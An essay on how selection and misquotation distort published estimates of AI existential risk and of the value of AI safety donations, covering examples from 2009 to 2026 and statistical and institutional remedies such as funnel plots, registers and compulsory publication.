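In 2009, MichaelGR, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked why he should give $1,000 to the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, instead of the SENS Foundation, which works on ageing. He had given about six times as much to SENS as to the institute, partly because he could see more directly how a dollar would speed up SENS's research.

Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute wrote a long answer. Most of it described the institute's papers and projects, including a summer programme that had cost about $30,000 for 15 people, and explained that another $1,000 would buy nearly a month of a research assistant's time. Near the end she gave a figure she said she "might very crudely ballpark": 8 expected current lives saved per dollar donated, plus a far larger number of future lives. She suggested that MichaelGR try a similar estimate for SENS and also consider the Future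 of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

Another reader took the figure of 8 lives per dollar and calculated that the institute was at least 1,500 times as effective as the life-saving charities GiveWell rated best, and that a donor could save as many people as Oskar Schindler for $150. The reader also mentioned a large margin of error and said the institute would probably either fail completely or succeed completely. Two other readers wanted Salamon's answer posted on the institute's blog.

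If the reader took the 8 at face value, a multiple of 1,500 implies that the best charities saved a life for about $190. That is close to the $200 that the philosopher Peter Singer was quoting in 2009, a widely repeated figure that turned out to be far too low. GiveWell later estimated $1,600 for one leading charity, which would have raised the multiple to 12,800. So the comparison may have combined two unreliable numbers, and correcting only the charity figure would have made the institute look even better.

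Salamon also presented the calculation in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. On her slide, she estimated that half a day of work would save about 800 lives, and that $100 of funding would save about the same number. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it relied on many simplifications and estimates, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she then said she had discussed it with a lot of people and that "the bargain seems robust". She thought that if AI improved more slowly than she had assumed, the result might be ten times lower and still extraordinarily good.

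The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live. Its writer noted the two main inputs, a 7% risk and about 7 billion lives, and thought that estimates of this kind always have a touch of the absurd. The post gives the result only as "some dollar amount", so it omits the figure that later critics found very useful.

The two inputs show how bold the claim was. A 7% chance of killing 7 billion people is 490 million expected deaths. At 8 lives per dollar, about $61 million would remove the entire risk if every dollar did as much good as the first. In the units Rethink Priorities later used, 8 lives per dollar is about 11,400 basis points per $1 billion, roughly 7,000 times the figure in the better of its two scenarios for a hypothetical project. The first donations to a neglected field should achieve more than later ones, but diminishing returns seem unlikely to explain all of so large a gap.

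The figure came up again in 2011, when the institute announced that several donors would match up to $125,000 in gifts. Peter Wildeford called 8 lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and wrote that he would give his money to the institute if the claim was true. Someone else thought a rough calculation that produces such a number is probably wrong.

A third commenter, who had not watched the talk, converted the figure into a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction per dollar. At that rate, doubling the institute's budget for a year would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction, which the commenter did not find obviously crazy. This is the same claim and sounds much more modest, but people kept repeating the figure in lives per dollar.

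### The critic, the defenders and the 2009 reply

In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a critic of MIRI, published a page of numbers about the institute. One entry credited Salamon with an estimate of 8 lives saved per dollar donated to MIRI.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, objected that Kruel had left out important context, especially Salamon's warning not to trust the calculation too much. Muehlhauser then quoted her remark about robustness and said he definitely disagreed with it. Salamon agreed with him, saying that the issue seemed more complicated than it had in 2009 and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. Her estimate of what a donation achieves had fallen, "though still high".

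She did not give a new figure in that comment. Another user asked for one and said that even a range as loose as $1 to $50 per life would be interesting, which would have been 8 to 400 times less favourable than the original. When someone asked whether MIRI had ever retracted the estimate, Muehlhauser replied that the institute had no official positions on questions like this, only the opinions of individuals. The retraction is therefore a comment in a different discussion, and someone who finds the 2009 answer may never see it.

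One defender of MIRI accused Kruel of three serious misrepresentations, saying that the estimate was never about funding MIRI, that Salamon had surrounded it with caveats, and that she had since retracted it. On the first point, the defender argued that the talk had estimated the value of a good outcome from advanced AI, and that MIRI studied only one way of getting there.

The 2009 answer contradicts this, because Salamon was telling a prospective donor what the institute offered and her unit was lives "per dollar donated". The defence is a little more plausible for the talk, where the slide referred to funding in general, although The New Atlantis reported that Salamon ended by asking people to fund AI research and the institute. The second complaint is fair, since a reader of Kruel's entry would not learn how rough Salamon had said the number was. But the entry also omits the claim of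 robustness that came with those caveats, so it makes her look more confident in one way and less confident in another. The third is unfair to the original entry, because Salamon retracted the estimate after Kruel had published it, when she agreed with a comment that already discussed his page.

Supporters repeated the figure as a striking reason to donate, and Kruel repeated it as a reason to distrust the institute. A more cautious estimate would have been less useful to both, so reading critics as well as supporters does not necessarily correct the bias toward extreme estimates. Someone who read the 2011 fundraising discussion and then Kruel's page would have met the same extreme number twice, and could easily have taken it for the standard view among people who worried about AI.

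### "Half of AI researchers"

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. It received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. Of the respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

Other people shortened this to the claim that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The short version generalizes from the respondents to AI researchers as a whole, and it replaces an outcome for which extinction was only an example with extinction itself. It also leaves out that most respondents put the chance below 10%, which is an equally accurate summary of the same answers.

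Even if all 738 people answered the question, only about 354 gave 10% or more, which is 8% of those contacted. Without assumptions about how the others would have answered, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 8% to 91%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, given what Grace later found about who replies to these surveys. But readers who see only "half of AI researchers" have no reason to ask about the people who didn't answer.

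On LessWrong, several readers asked authors to change their wording. One suspected non-response bias, because machine learning researchers showed so little concern in public. The post's author thought the possibility of bias would be obvious, but agreed that the wording should remind readers of it and changed the sentence to begin with "In a survey". In another discussion, a user suggested quoting the sample size and response rate in full, which takes two sentences instead of half of one.

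Critics can miss information too. One reader called the short version misleading without knowing about the precautions against non-response bias. After another user pointed them out and offered to bet that a higher response rate would not change the results, the first reader became more willing to treat the sample as representative.

Another correction seems to have been mistaken. One commenter reported that only 149 of the 738 respondents had given a probability for the extremely bad outcome on a version of the question that did not mention humans' inability to control AI. AI Impacts explains that it asks everyone about extremely bad outcomes, and separately divides people among differently worded questions about extinction or disempowerment. The 48% comes from the question everyone was asked, so the figure of 149 is probably for one of the others. A reader who accepted the correction would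 have thought that the 48% was based on about a fifth of the actual number of respondents.

Some results sound less alarming when repeated. About half of the optimists in the 2023 wave gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad, but Gizmodo described their figure only as "non-zero", which could also mean one in a billion. In a caption on the same article, Gizmodo wrote that "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control, when about two-fifths to half of them gave 10% or more, depending on the question.

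### A correction that kept the same number

The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its expert panel in November 2025. The average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute compared this with the much bolder forecasts of AI companies' leaders.

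The 23% came from a different question, as Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. The institute had asked the panel to predict what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for what had happened.

The two can differ a lot. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panellists they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share they expect to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scored answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the expected share:

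expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A blogger called titotal, who worked through the problem in detail, used the example of an expert with a 23% probability of rapid progress. If that expert expects 90% of panellists to recognise rapid progress and 20% to report it wrongly, the best answer is 36%. Rearranging the formula shows which beliefs could lie behind a reported 23%:

p = (expected share − b) ÷ (a − b)

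| Choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Choose "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original description was right only in special cases, such as the first row, where the panel never makes a mistake. Few respondents can have done this algebra in the middle of a long survey. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and one experienced forecaster on the panel admitted he had misread the question. The average probably mixes predictions of the vote with ordinary probabilities, and no formula can separate them.

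One of the report's authors quickly accepted a simpler criticism from Bouchard, that reality might not closely fit any of the scenarios, so the results should be described in terms of which one would fit best. Bouchard added the objection about votes on 20 November, and by 2 December the institute had changed both the report and its forum post. In the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

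Ezra Karger of the institute defended the question's design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, which would make a direct forecast harder to score than a count of votes. He also thought the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings because each had other evidence to support it. Titotal accepted that this was only one question out of 18, but replied that people often pick single findings out of long reports and were especially likely to pick this one. The institute had used it twice in its introductory post.

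The corrected sentence is accurate but awkward to quote. It still uses the 23% figure, so a writer who has already cited that figure may not notice that its meaning has changed. The old version also survives in an automatically generated summary below the corrected forum post, where the experts give "only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress.

### Lists of famous people's estimates

Journalists often introduce the subject by listing well-known people and their *p(doom)*, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The article also warns that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

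Axios published a list of this kind on the same day, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had said that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. In response to suspicion that this was a blunder or a marketing stunt, Axios pointed out that influential people had said similar things for years. It cited 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, "as high as 20%" from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the year before.

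An average of these four entries would have no clear meaning because they are different kinds of estimate. Hubinger gave a minimum and a ten-year deadline, Hinton a range, Musk something like a maximum, and Amodei a single number.

The list reasonably answers whether Hubinger is alone, but it is a poor sample of expert opinion, because someone who compiles a list to show that a view is common will naturally leave out people who don't hold it. If Axios had drawn four researchers at random from the 2023 survey, where 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance, all four would have given at least 10% only 2% to 7% of the time.

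Writers who want to show disagreement can pair Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers it effectively zero. Both men are well known partly because their positions are so clear. Pairing them makes the field look evenly split between near-certainty and dismissal. A reader who took the midpoint would put the risk at about 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey.

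Both kinds of list tend to leave out a researcher who thinks the risk is 3% and has never said so in public, and one who thinks that no number would mean anything. People who refuse to give a probability may have thought about the question as carefully as those who give one, but a list of numbers can't include them. Journalists also don't usually ask for estimates from people who aren't already famous.

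A more systematic list, MichaelA's database of published estimates, has some of the same problems. In the discussion of Bensinger's survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, MichaelA warned that most of the estimates in the database were not directly comparable. Two came from philosophers. Joe Carlsmith's estimate covered one type of catastrophe before 2070. Toby Ord's covered the next hundred years, and he thought there was a substantial chance that transformative AI would arrive later than that. A figure from a conference on global catastrophic risks covered only extinction caused by superintelligent AI. MichaelA compared the numbers anyway, but told readers to take the comparison with "oodles of salt".

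## How to detect and correct for selection

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much selection has distorted a set of published results, without seeing the missing ones, by looking for patterns that a complete set would not contain. Their methods need many studies of the same question, which AI safety doesn't have, but a simpler version of the same reasoning works with a few estimates.

### Funnel plots

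A *funnel plot* is a chart with one point for each published estimate. The horizontal axis shows the estimate, and the vertical axis shows its precision, usually as one divided by the *standard error* (a measure of how far chance is likely to move an estimate from the truth). Precise estimates cluster at the top and imprecise ones spread out below, so a complete set looks like an upside-down funnel. If researchers hide low estimates, the bottom left of the funnel is missing.

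To measure how lopsided the funnel is, researchers fit a line:

estimate = corrected mean + slope × standard error

Without selection, the slope should be about zero, because imprecise studies should overestimate as often as they underestimate. The corrected mean is the line's prediction for a perfectly precise study.

Suppose the true effect is 1 and journals publish only results at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Nearly all studies with a standard error of 0.25 pass this test, and the published ones average 1.01. Studies with a standard error of 1 pass only if they greatly overestimate the effect, and the published ones average about 2.5. If these two averages are plotted against standard error, the line through them has a slope of almost 2, which is a clear sign of selection. But the corrected mean, which is the line's value at a standard error of zero, is 0.52, about half the true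 effect.

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, accept the slope as a test for selection, though it misses some kinds. They warn that the corrected mean may be misleading because the true relationship is a curve.

### Selection models

Andrews and Kasy instead show two ways to estimate the *relative publication probability*, which is the chance that one kind of result reaches the public divided by the chance that another kind does.

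One method uses replications, in which researchers repeat each published study on a new sample with the same protocol. If publication did not depend on the result, the original and the repeat would be interchangeable, so a significant original with an insignificant repeat would be as common as the reverse. If significant originals with insignificant repeats are ten times as common as the reverse, and the two studies are the same size, significant results are ten times as likely to be published.

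The other way to detect selection needs only published estimates and their standard errors. Without selection, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise studies with extra random noise. If insignificant results are scarcer among the imprecise studies than this predicts, the size of the gap shows how strongly publication favours significant results. This works only if precise and imprecise studies measure effects of the same typical size.

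Estimates of publication selection differ greatly by field. In experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy found that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, studies that found significant job losses were about three times as likely to be published. In research on treating children for parasitic worms, selection seemed to favour *insignificant* results, although the data were too noisy to rule out the absence of selection.

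Both methods give only ratios, which are enough to correct an average but do not show how many results are missing.

### The social cost of carbon

Climate economics is a closer comparison for AI safety than laboratory experiments, because its estimates also come from models whose authors choose the inputs. The social cost of carbon is the damage done by emitting one more ton. In *Selective Reporting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2015) gathered 809 estimates from 101 studies, with a mean of $290 per ton and a median of $99. They cite the economist Robert Pindyck's complaint that such models "can be used to obtain almost any result one desires".

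Only 267 of the estimates included a measure of uncertainty, and those estimates were unusually high, with a mean of $411. Havranek and colleagues approximated standard errors from the lower end of each reported range, because they suspected that authors avoided reporting estimates whose range included zero. In their simplest test the slope was 1.7. If authors had hidden every such estimate, the slope would have been about 2.

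That test gave a corrected mean of $134, and others gave figures statistically indistinguishable from zero. The corrections therefore removed between two-thirds of the average and all of it, a range too wide to be much help to a government setting a carbon tax.

Some low estimates may be missing because the models used could not produce them. In one popular family of models, climate change is always harmful, so the estimated cost cannot be negative. When Havranek and colleagues excluded that family, four of their five tests still showed selective reporting. They also point out that the average is too high whether authors hide low results or build models that can't produce them.

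When a model multiplies uncertain inputs, larger estimates tend to have wider ranges even without selection. If the lower end of every range were a third of the central estimate, the fitted line would have a slope of 2.9 and a corrected mean of zero, even if every author had published everything. Havranek and colleagues found that lopsided ranges mostly did not explain their result, but their check can't rule out this proportional pattern. Risk-reduction estimates are also products of uncertain inputs, so a funnel plot of them could show severe selection where none existed.

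### Why these methods don't work for AI safety yet

Nobody could draw a useful funnel plot for AI safety, because the thirteen public estimates use at least ten units and none has a standard error for its final result. When modellers give a range, it mostly reflects their own doubts about the inputs, so two modellers with the same evidence could give ranges of very different widths.

Replication is more promising. A second modeller could estimate each programme's value in the same unit and with the same instructions, without seeing the published figure. If publication had not favoured high estimates, the second figure should be higher than the first about half the time. If it was lower for at least nine out of ten programmes, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce that result only about 1% of the time.

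This test would also detect optimism in the original estimates, such as the kind that sponsors seem to introduce in health economics. It could not separate optimism from selection, but a donor needs to correct for both. The closest example so far is Nuño Sempere's rerun of the resilient foods model, which gave a much less confident answer than the original. But Sempere had seen the original result, and one case is weak evidence.

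### Correcting an average by hand

A reader who cannot estimate the relative publication probability can still try several values and see how much the answer changes. Suppose 80% of published programmes score 3 and the rest score 1, so the published mean is 2.6. If high scores are k times as likely to be published, each one should count 1/k as much as a low score:

corrected mean = (0.8 × 3 ÷ k + 0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.8 ÷ k + 0.2)

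With k at 4, this is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2.0. The table gives other values, along with fields where researchers have found roughly the same ratio.

| High scores are published | Field with a similar ratio | True share of high scores | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | | 80% | 2.6 |
| 2 times as often | Antidepressant trials | 67% | 2.3 |
| 3 times as often | TESS survey experiments, minimum wages | 57% | 2.1 |
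| 4 times as often | | 50% | 2.0 |
| 10 times as often | | 29% | 1.6 |
| 30 times as often | Experimental economics and psychology | 12% | 1.2 |

These fields are only a loose guide, because their ratios mostly concern statistical significance, which AI safety estimates rarely involve. A reader who finds any ratio from 4 to 10 plausible should report a corrected mean of 1.6 to 2.0.

Reporting a range keeps the assumption behind a correction visible, so people can argue about it. Some donors might prefer a simple rule, such as halving every published figure, but that hides the assumption. Halving gives a mean of 1.3, which is correct only if high scores are about 23 times as likely to be published. A donor might well reject that assumption if somebody stated it.

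The range also shows whether the uncertainty matters for a decision. Suppose a donor could give to this group of programmes or to another cause worth 1.5 on the same scale. The programmes are the better choice unless high scores are more than 12 times as likely to be published as low ones. If the other cause is worth 2.2, a ratio of 2.7 is enough to reverse this. The donor then has to judge whether publication is that selective, which is easier than finding the exact ratio.

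The correction applies to the average, so it does not mean that a programme with a published 3 deserves a lower score. It also can't recover results of a kind that nobody publishes. None of the thirteen public estimates shows net harm, so giving more weight to the low ones can't produce a negative average. If a tenth of all completed estimates showed a harm of −5 and the rest averaged 2.0, the true mean would be 1.3. Readers have to adjust for possible unpublished harms separately, and there is hardly any evidence on how large that adjustment should be.

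### Registering evaluations before the result is known

Registering AI safety evaluations before they begin would help readers see which results are missing. Havranek and colleagues note that many leading medical journals consider a clinical trial only if its researchers registered it in advance. An AI safety register could list the programme, the evaluator, the funder, and the unit and comparison the evaluator plans to use. Recording the unit in advance would also make it harder to calculate several versions of a result and publish the most flattering one.

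Even a bare count of evaluations would help. Suppose the public sees 40 scores of 3 and 10 scores of 1, and a register shows that evaluators completed 100 evaluations. The true mean can't be lower than 1.8, which is what it would be if all 50 missing scores were 1s. High scores also can't be more than six times as likely to be published as low scores, which rules out the tenfold case in the table. If the register showed only 60 evaluations, the mean could be no lower than 2.3.

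Registration suits planned evaluations that cost thousands of dollars, but it would miss rough estimates like the two Thomas Larsen made in a forum comment, because nobody would have registered them first. A register should also record when an evaluator stops early. In 2023, Giving What We Can began investigating the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by their effect on wellbeing, but decided not to finish. Giving What We Can disclosed this, but a less open evaluator could start several evaluations and quietly drop the ones that were going badly.

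### Committing to publish, and paying evaluators independently

Readers can use a register to see that a result is missing. To make the result available as well, evaluators can commit in their contracts, before they start, to publishing it whatever the outcome. The organisers of AI Safety Camp said they would not have wanted Arb Research to hide a bad result, but donors had no way to check that intention in advance.

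Giving What We Can has shown that an evaluator can publish an unfavourable decision without much conflict. In 2025 it looked again at the Happier Lives Institute and chose not to rely on its recommendations yet. The institute's reply appears below *GWWC’s 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025). In one test, Giving What We Can put assumptions from the institute's 2024 model of another charity into the institute's 2022 model of a malaria charity. The malaria charity then looked about as good as those the institute recommended. Readers can use this test without private information. Holton did something similar when he applied the Center for AI Safety's time discount to his estimate for the camp.

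The Unjournal, a nonprofit that organises reviews of research outside academic journals, goes further in separating payment from the result. It pays reviewers an average of at least $450, charges researchers nothing, and publishes the reviews and ratings with the researchers' responses. Reviewers can stay anonymous, which should help people who fear the consequences of criticising a colleague. Its money has come from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it is not independent of AI safety funders, but it has little stake in whether a particular estimate is high or low.

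The Unjournal concentrates on economics and social science, but it also accepts impact assessments and cost-benefit analyses, so a risk-reduction estimate could qualify. Two reviews at its average rate would cost about $900, compared with $10,000 for Arb's evaluation of the camp. However, it reviews finished work that is already public, so its reviewers can find overly favorable assumptions but not results that were never made public.

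None of these remedies affects which programmes get an estimate. A funder could solve that by paying for evaluations of randomly chosen programmes, perhaps from all those that applied for a grant in a given year. If the evaluators published every result, each programme would have the same chance of a public estimate, and the covariance that causes the distortion would differ from zero only by chance. Twenty evaluations at Arb's price would cost $200,000, or about 0.6% of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away over its lifetime. No AI safety funder seems to do this.

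### Better information about surveys

Survey organisers can publish the list of people they invited, or the number invited from each organisation and type of job if names are too sensitive. Rob Bensinger gave approximate counts for his 2021 survey, which let readers check whether MIRI staff were overrepresented among the respondents. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security did not say how many people attended, so readers can't make a similar check.

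Following up non-respondents would help more. AI Impacts has compared respondents with non-respondents in several ways, but the most direct test is to choose some non-respondents at random and make a real effort to get their answers, by telephone or with a much larger payment. The corrected mean is then

mean for everyone invited = r × respondents' mean + (1 − r) × follow-up mean

where r is the response rate. In Bensinger's survey, 44 people gave a mean of 30% on the first question and about 73 did not reply. Suppose he had picked 15 of the 73 at random, all of them had answered, and their mean was 15%. The corrected mean would be about 21%. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% interval would run from roughly 14% to 28%. Without the follow-up, the mean for everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 74%. Fifteen more answers would therefore have told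 readers far more than another fifteen volunteers could, though in practice some of the 15 would probably refuse again.

Organisers can also include the answers of people who refuse individual publication in the overall median and mean. This would have been easy for the summit, which released answers only from the 59 respondents who consented. But if readers can see 59 individual answers and the mean of all 60, they can work out the missing one. Organisers should therefore release combined figures only when enough people have refused, perhaps ten, and should ask permission for this when they send out the survey.

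### What funders and evaluators publish in 2026

Several organisations use parts of these remedies, although most of what they publish is reasoning about grants and does not include a risk-reduction estimate.

The most open new project is grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money. In April 2026, its founders promised in *We’re building grantmaking.ai* that all applications, reviews and funding decisions in their first $1 million round would be public. By the time the round opened, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* described the applications as "mostly public". Applicants could keep sensitive details private, and funders had to ask for access to private comments from reviewers and other funders.

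This is still much more than other funders offer, because the public can see applications that did not get funding. Manifund, which distributes the grants, says recipients commit to posting progress updates every quarter. Rejected applicants don't have to post updates, so it will be harder to learn whether the reviewers turned down any good projects.

Unfavourable opinions are the hardest part of correcting for selection. In a discussion in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, one of the people behind the project wrote that negative comments could be a good signal but were somewhat risky, and considered showing them only to verified funders. That would protect applicants but create a new file drawer, since other readers would not see the criticism. Reviewers in the first round could also see one another's scores. One reader of the announcement worried that they would follow the earliest comments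 or the best-known names, and suggested collecting everyone's first opinion privately. The team had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for the first round.

Longview's public reports are less balanced than its private ones. In almost every case where Townsend could see the internal reasoning behind a grant from its public fund, that reasoning included possible downsides or a case against the grant. The public reports left these out. Townsend put most of the blame on his own organisation, Giving What We Can, which had written the reports with Longview's help. Longview Philanthropy plans to publish the fund's last report later in 2026, and including the missing arguments would take little extra work because they have already been written.

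Townsend also found that forecasts were optional in Longview Philanthropy's 2023 investigations, and that Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. Funders presumably renew fewer of the grants that go badly, so the checked forecasts would include too many successes. Longview now describes regular check-ins that compare each grant with expectations, but it does not promise to publish the results.

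EA Funds describes its new Transformative AI Fund as tolerant of failure. The fund's first quarterly report will be a useful test of that, because a fund that tolerates failure should soon have some failures to describe. If its sample write-ups cover only successes after a year or two, that would suggest selection.

Giving What We Can's evaluations are currently the main outside check on these funders, but they are limited. In 2023 it spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. It relies on funders to provide private documents, and some of the documents it saw had key details removed. Its 2025 round didn't cover any funder of AI safety work.

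### Would compulsory publication backfire?

If evaluators had to publish everything, organisations that expected a low score might refuse evaluation. Suppose 50 programmes would score 3 and 50 would score 1, so the true mean is 2. Under voluntary publication at the earlier rates of 80% and 20%, the published mean is 2.6. If publication is compulsory and half of the weak programmes refuse evaluation, 50 high scores and 25 low ones are published, with a mean of 2.3. The compulsory rule gives a mean closer to the true one unless more than three-quarters of the weak programmes refuse.

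Refusals would still do harm that this average leaves out. A frank private evaluation can help a weak programme improve, and the rule would prevent some of those evaluations. That is a good reason to exempt work that an organisation uses only internally, provided it can't later quote the result to donors.

Bland evaluations are the more serious danger. If evaluators publish everything but politely raise each 1 to a 2, the mean is 2.5, barely better than under voluntary publication, and readers can no longer tell how weak the weak programmes are. Longview's documents suggest that candour falls as the audience grows.

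Giving What We Can's evaluation of the Happier Lives Institute is a more encouraging example. Giving What We Can called its decision unusually difficult and wrote that reasonable people could disagree, but it still made specific criticisms, including low attendance at a therapy programme the institute had assessed. The institute replied that it felt "energised and encouraged", though this response may not be typical, because the institute was also hoping for a better result next time.

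A narrower rule could require evaluators to publish only the score, the date and who paid, and let them keep the written reasoning private. Readers could then calculate an average not distorted by selection. Evaluators could be blunt with the people they were assessing, though they might still round up the score.
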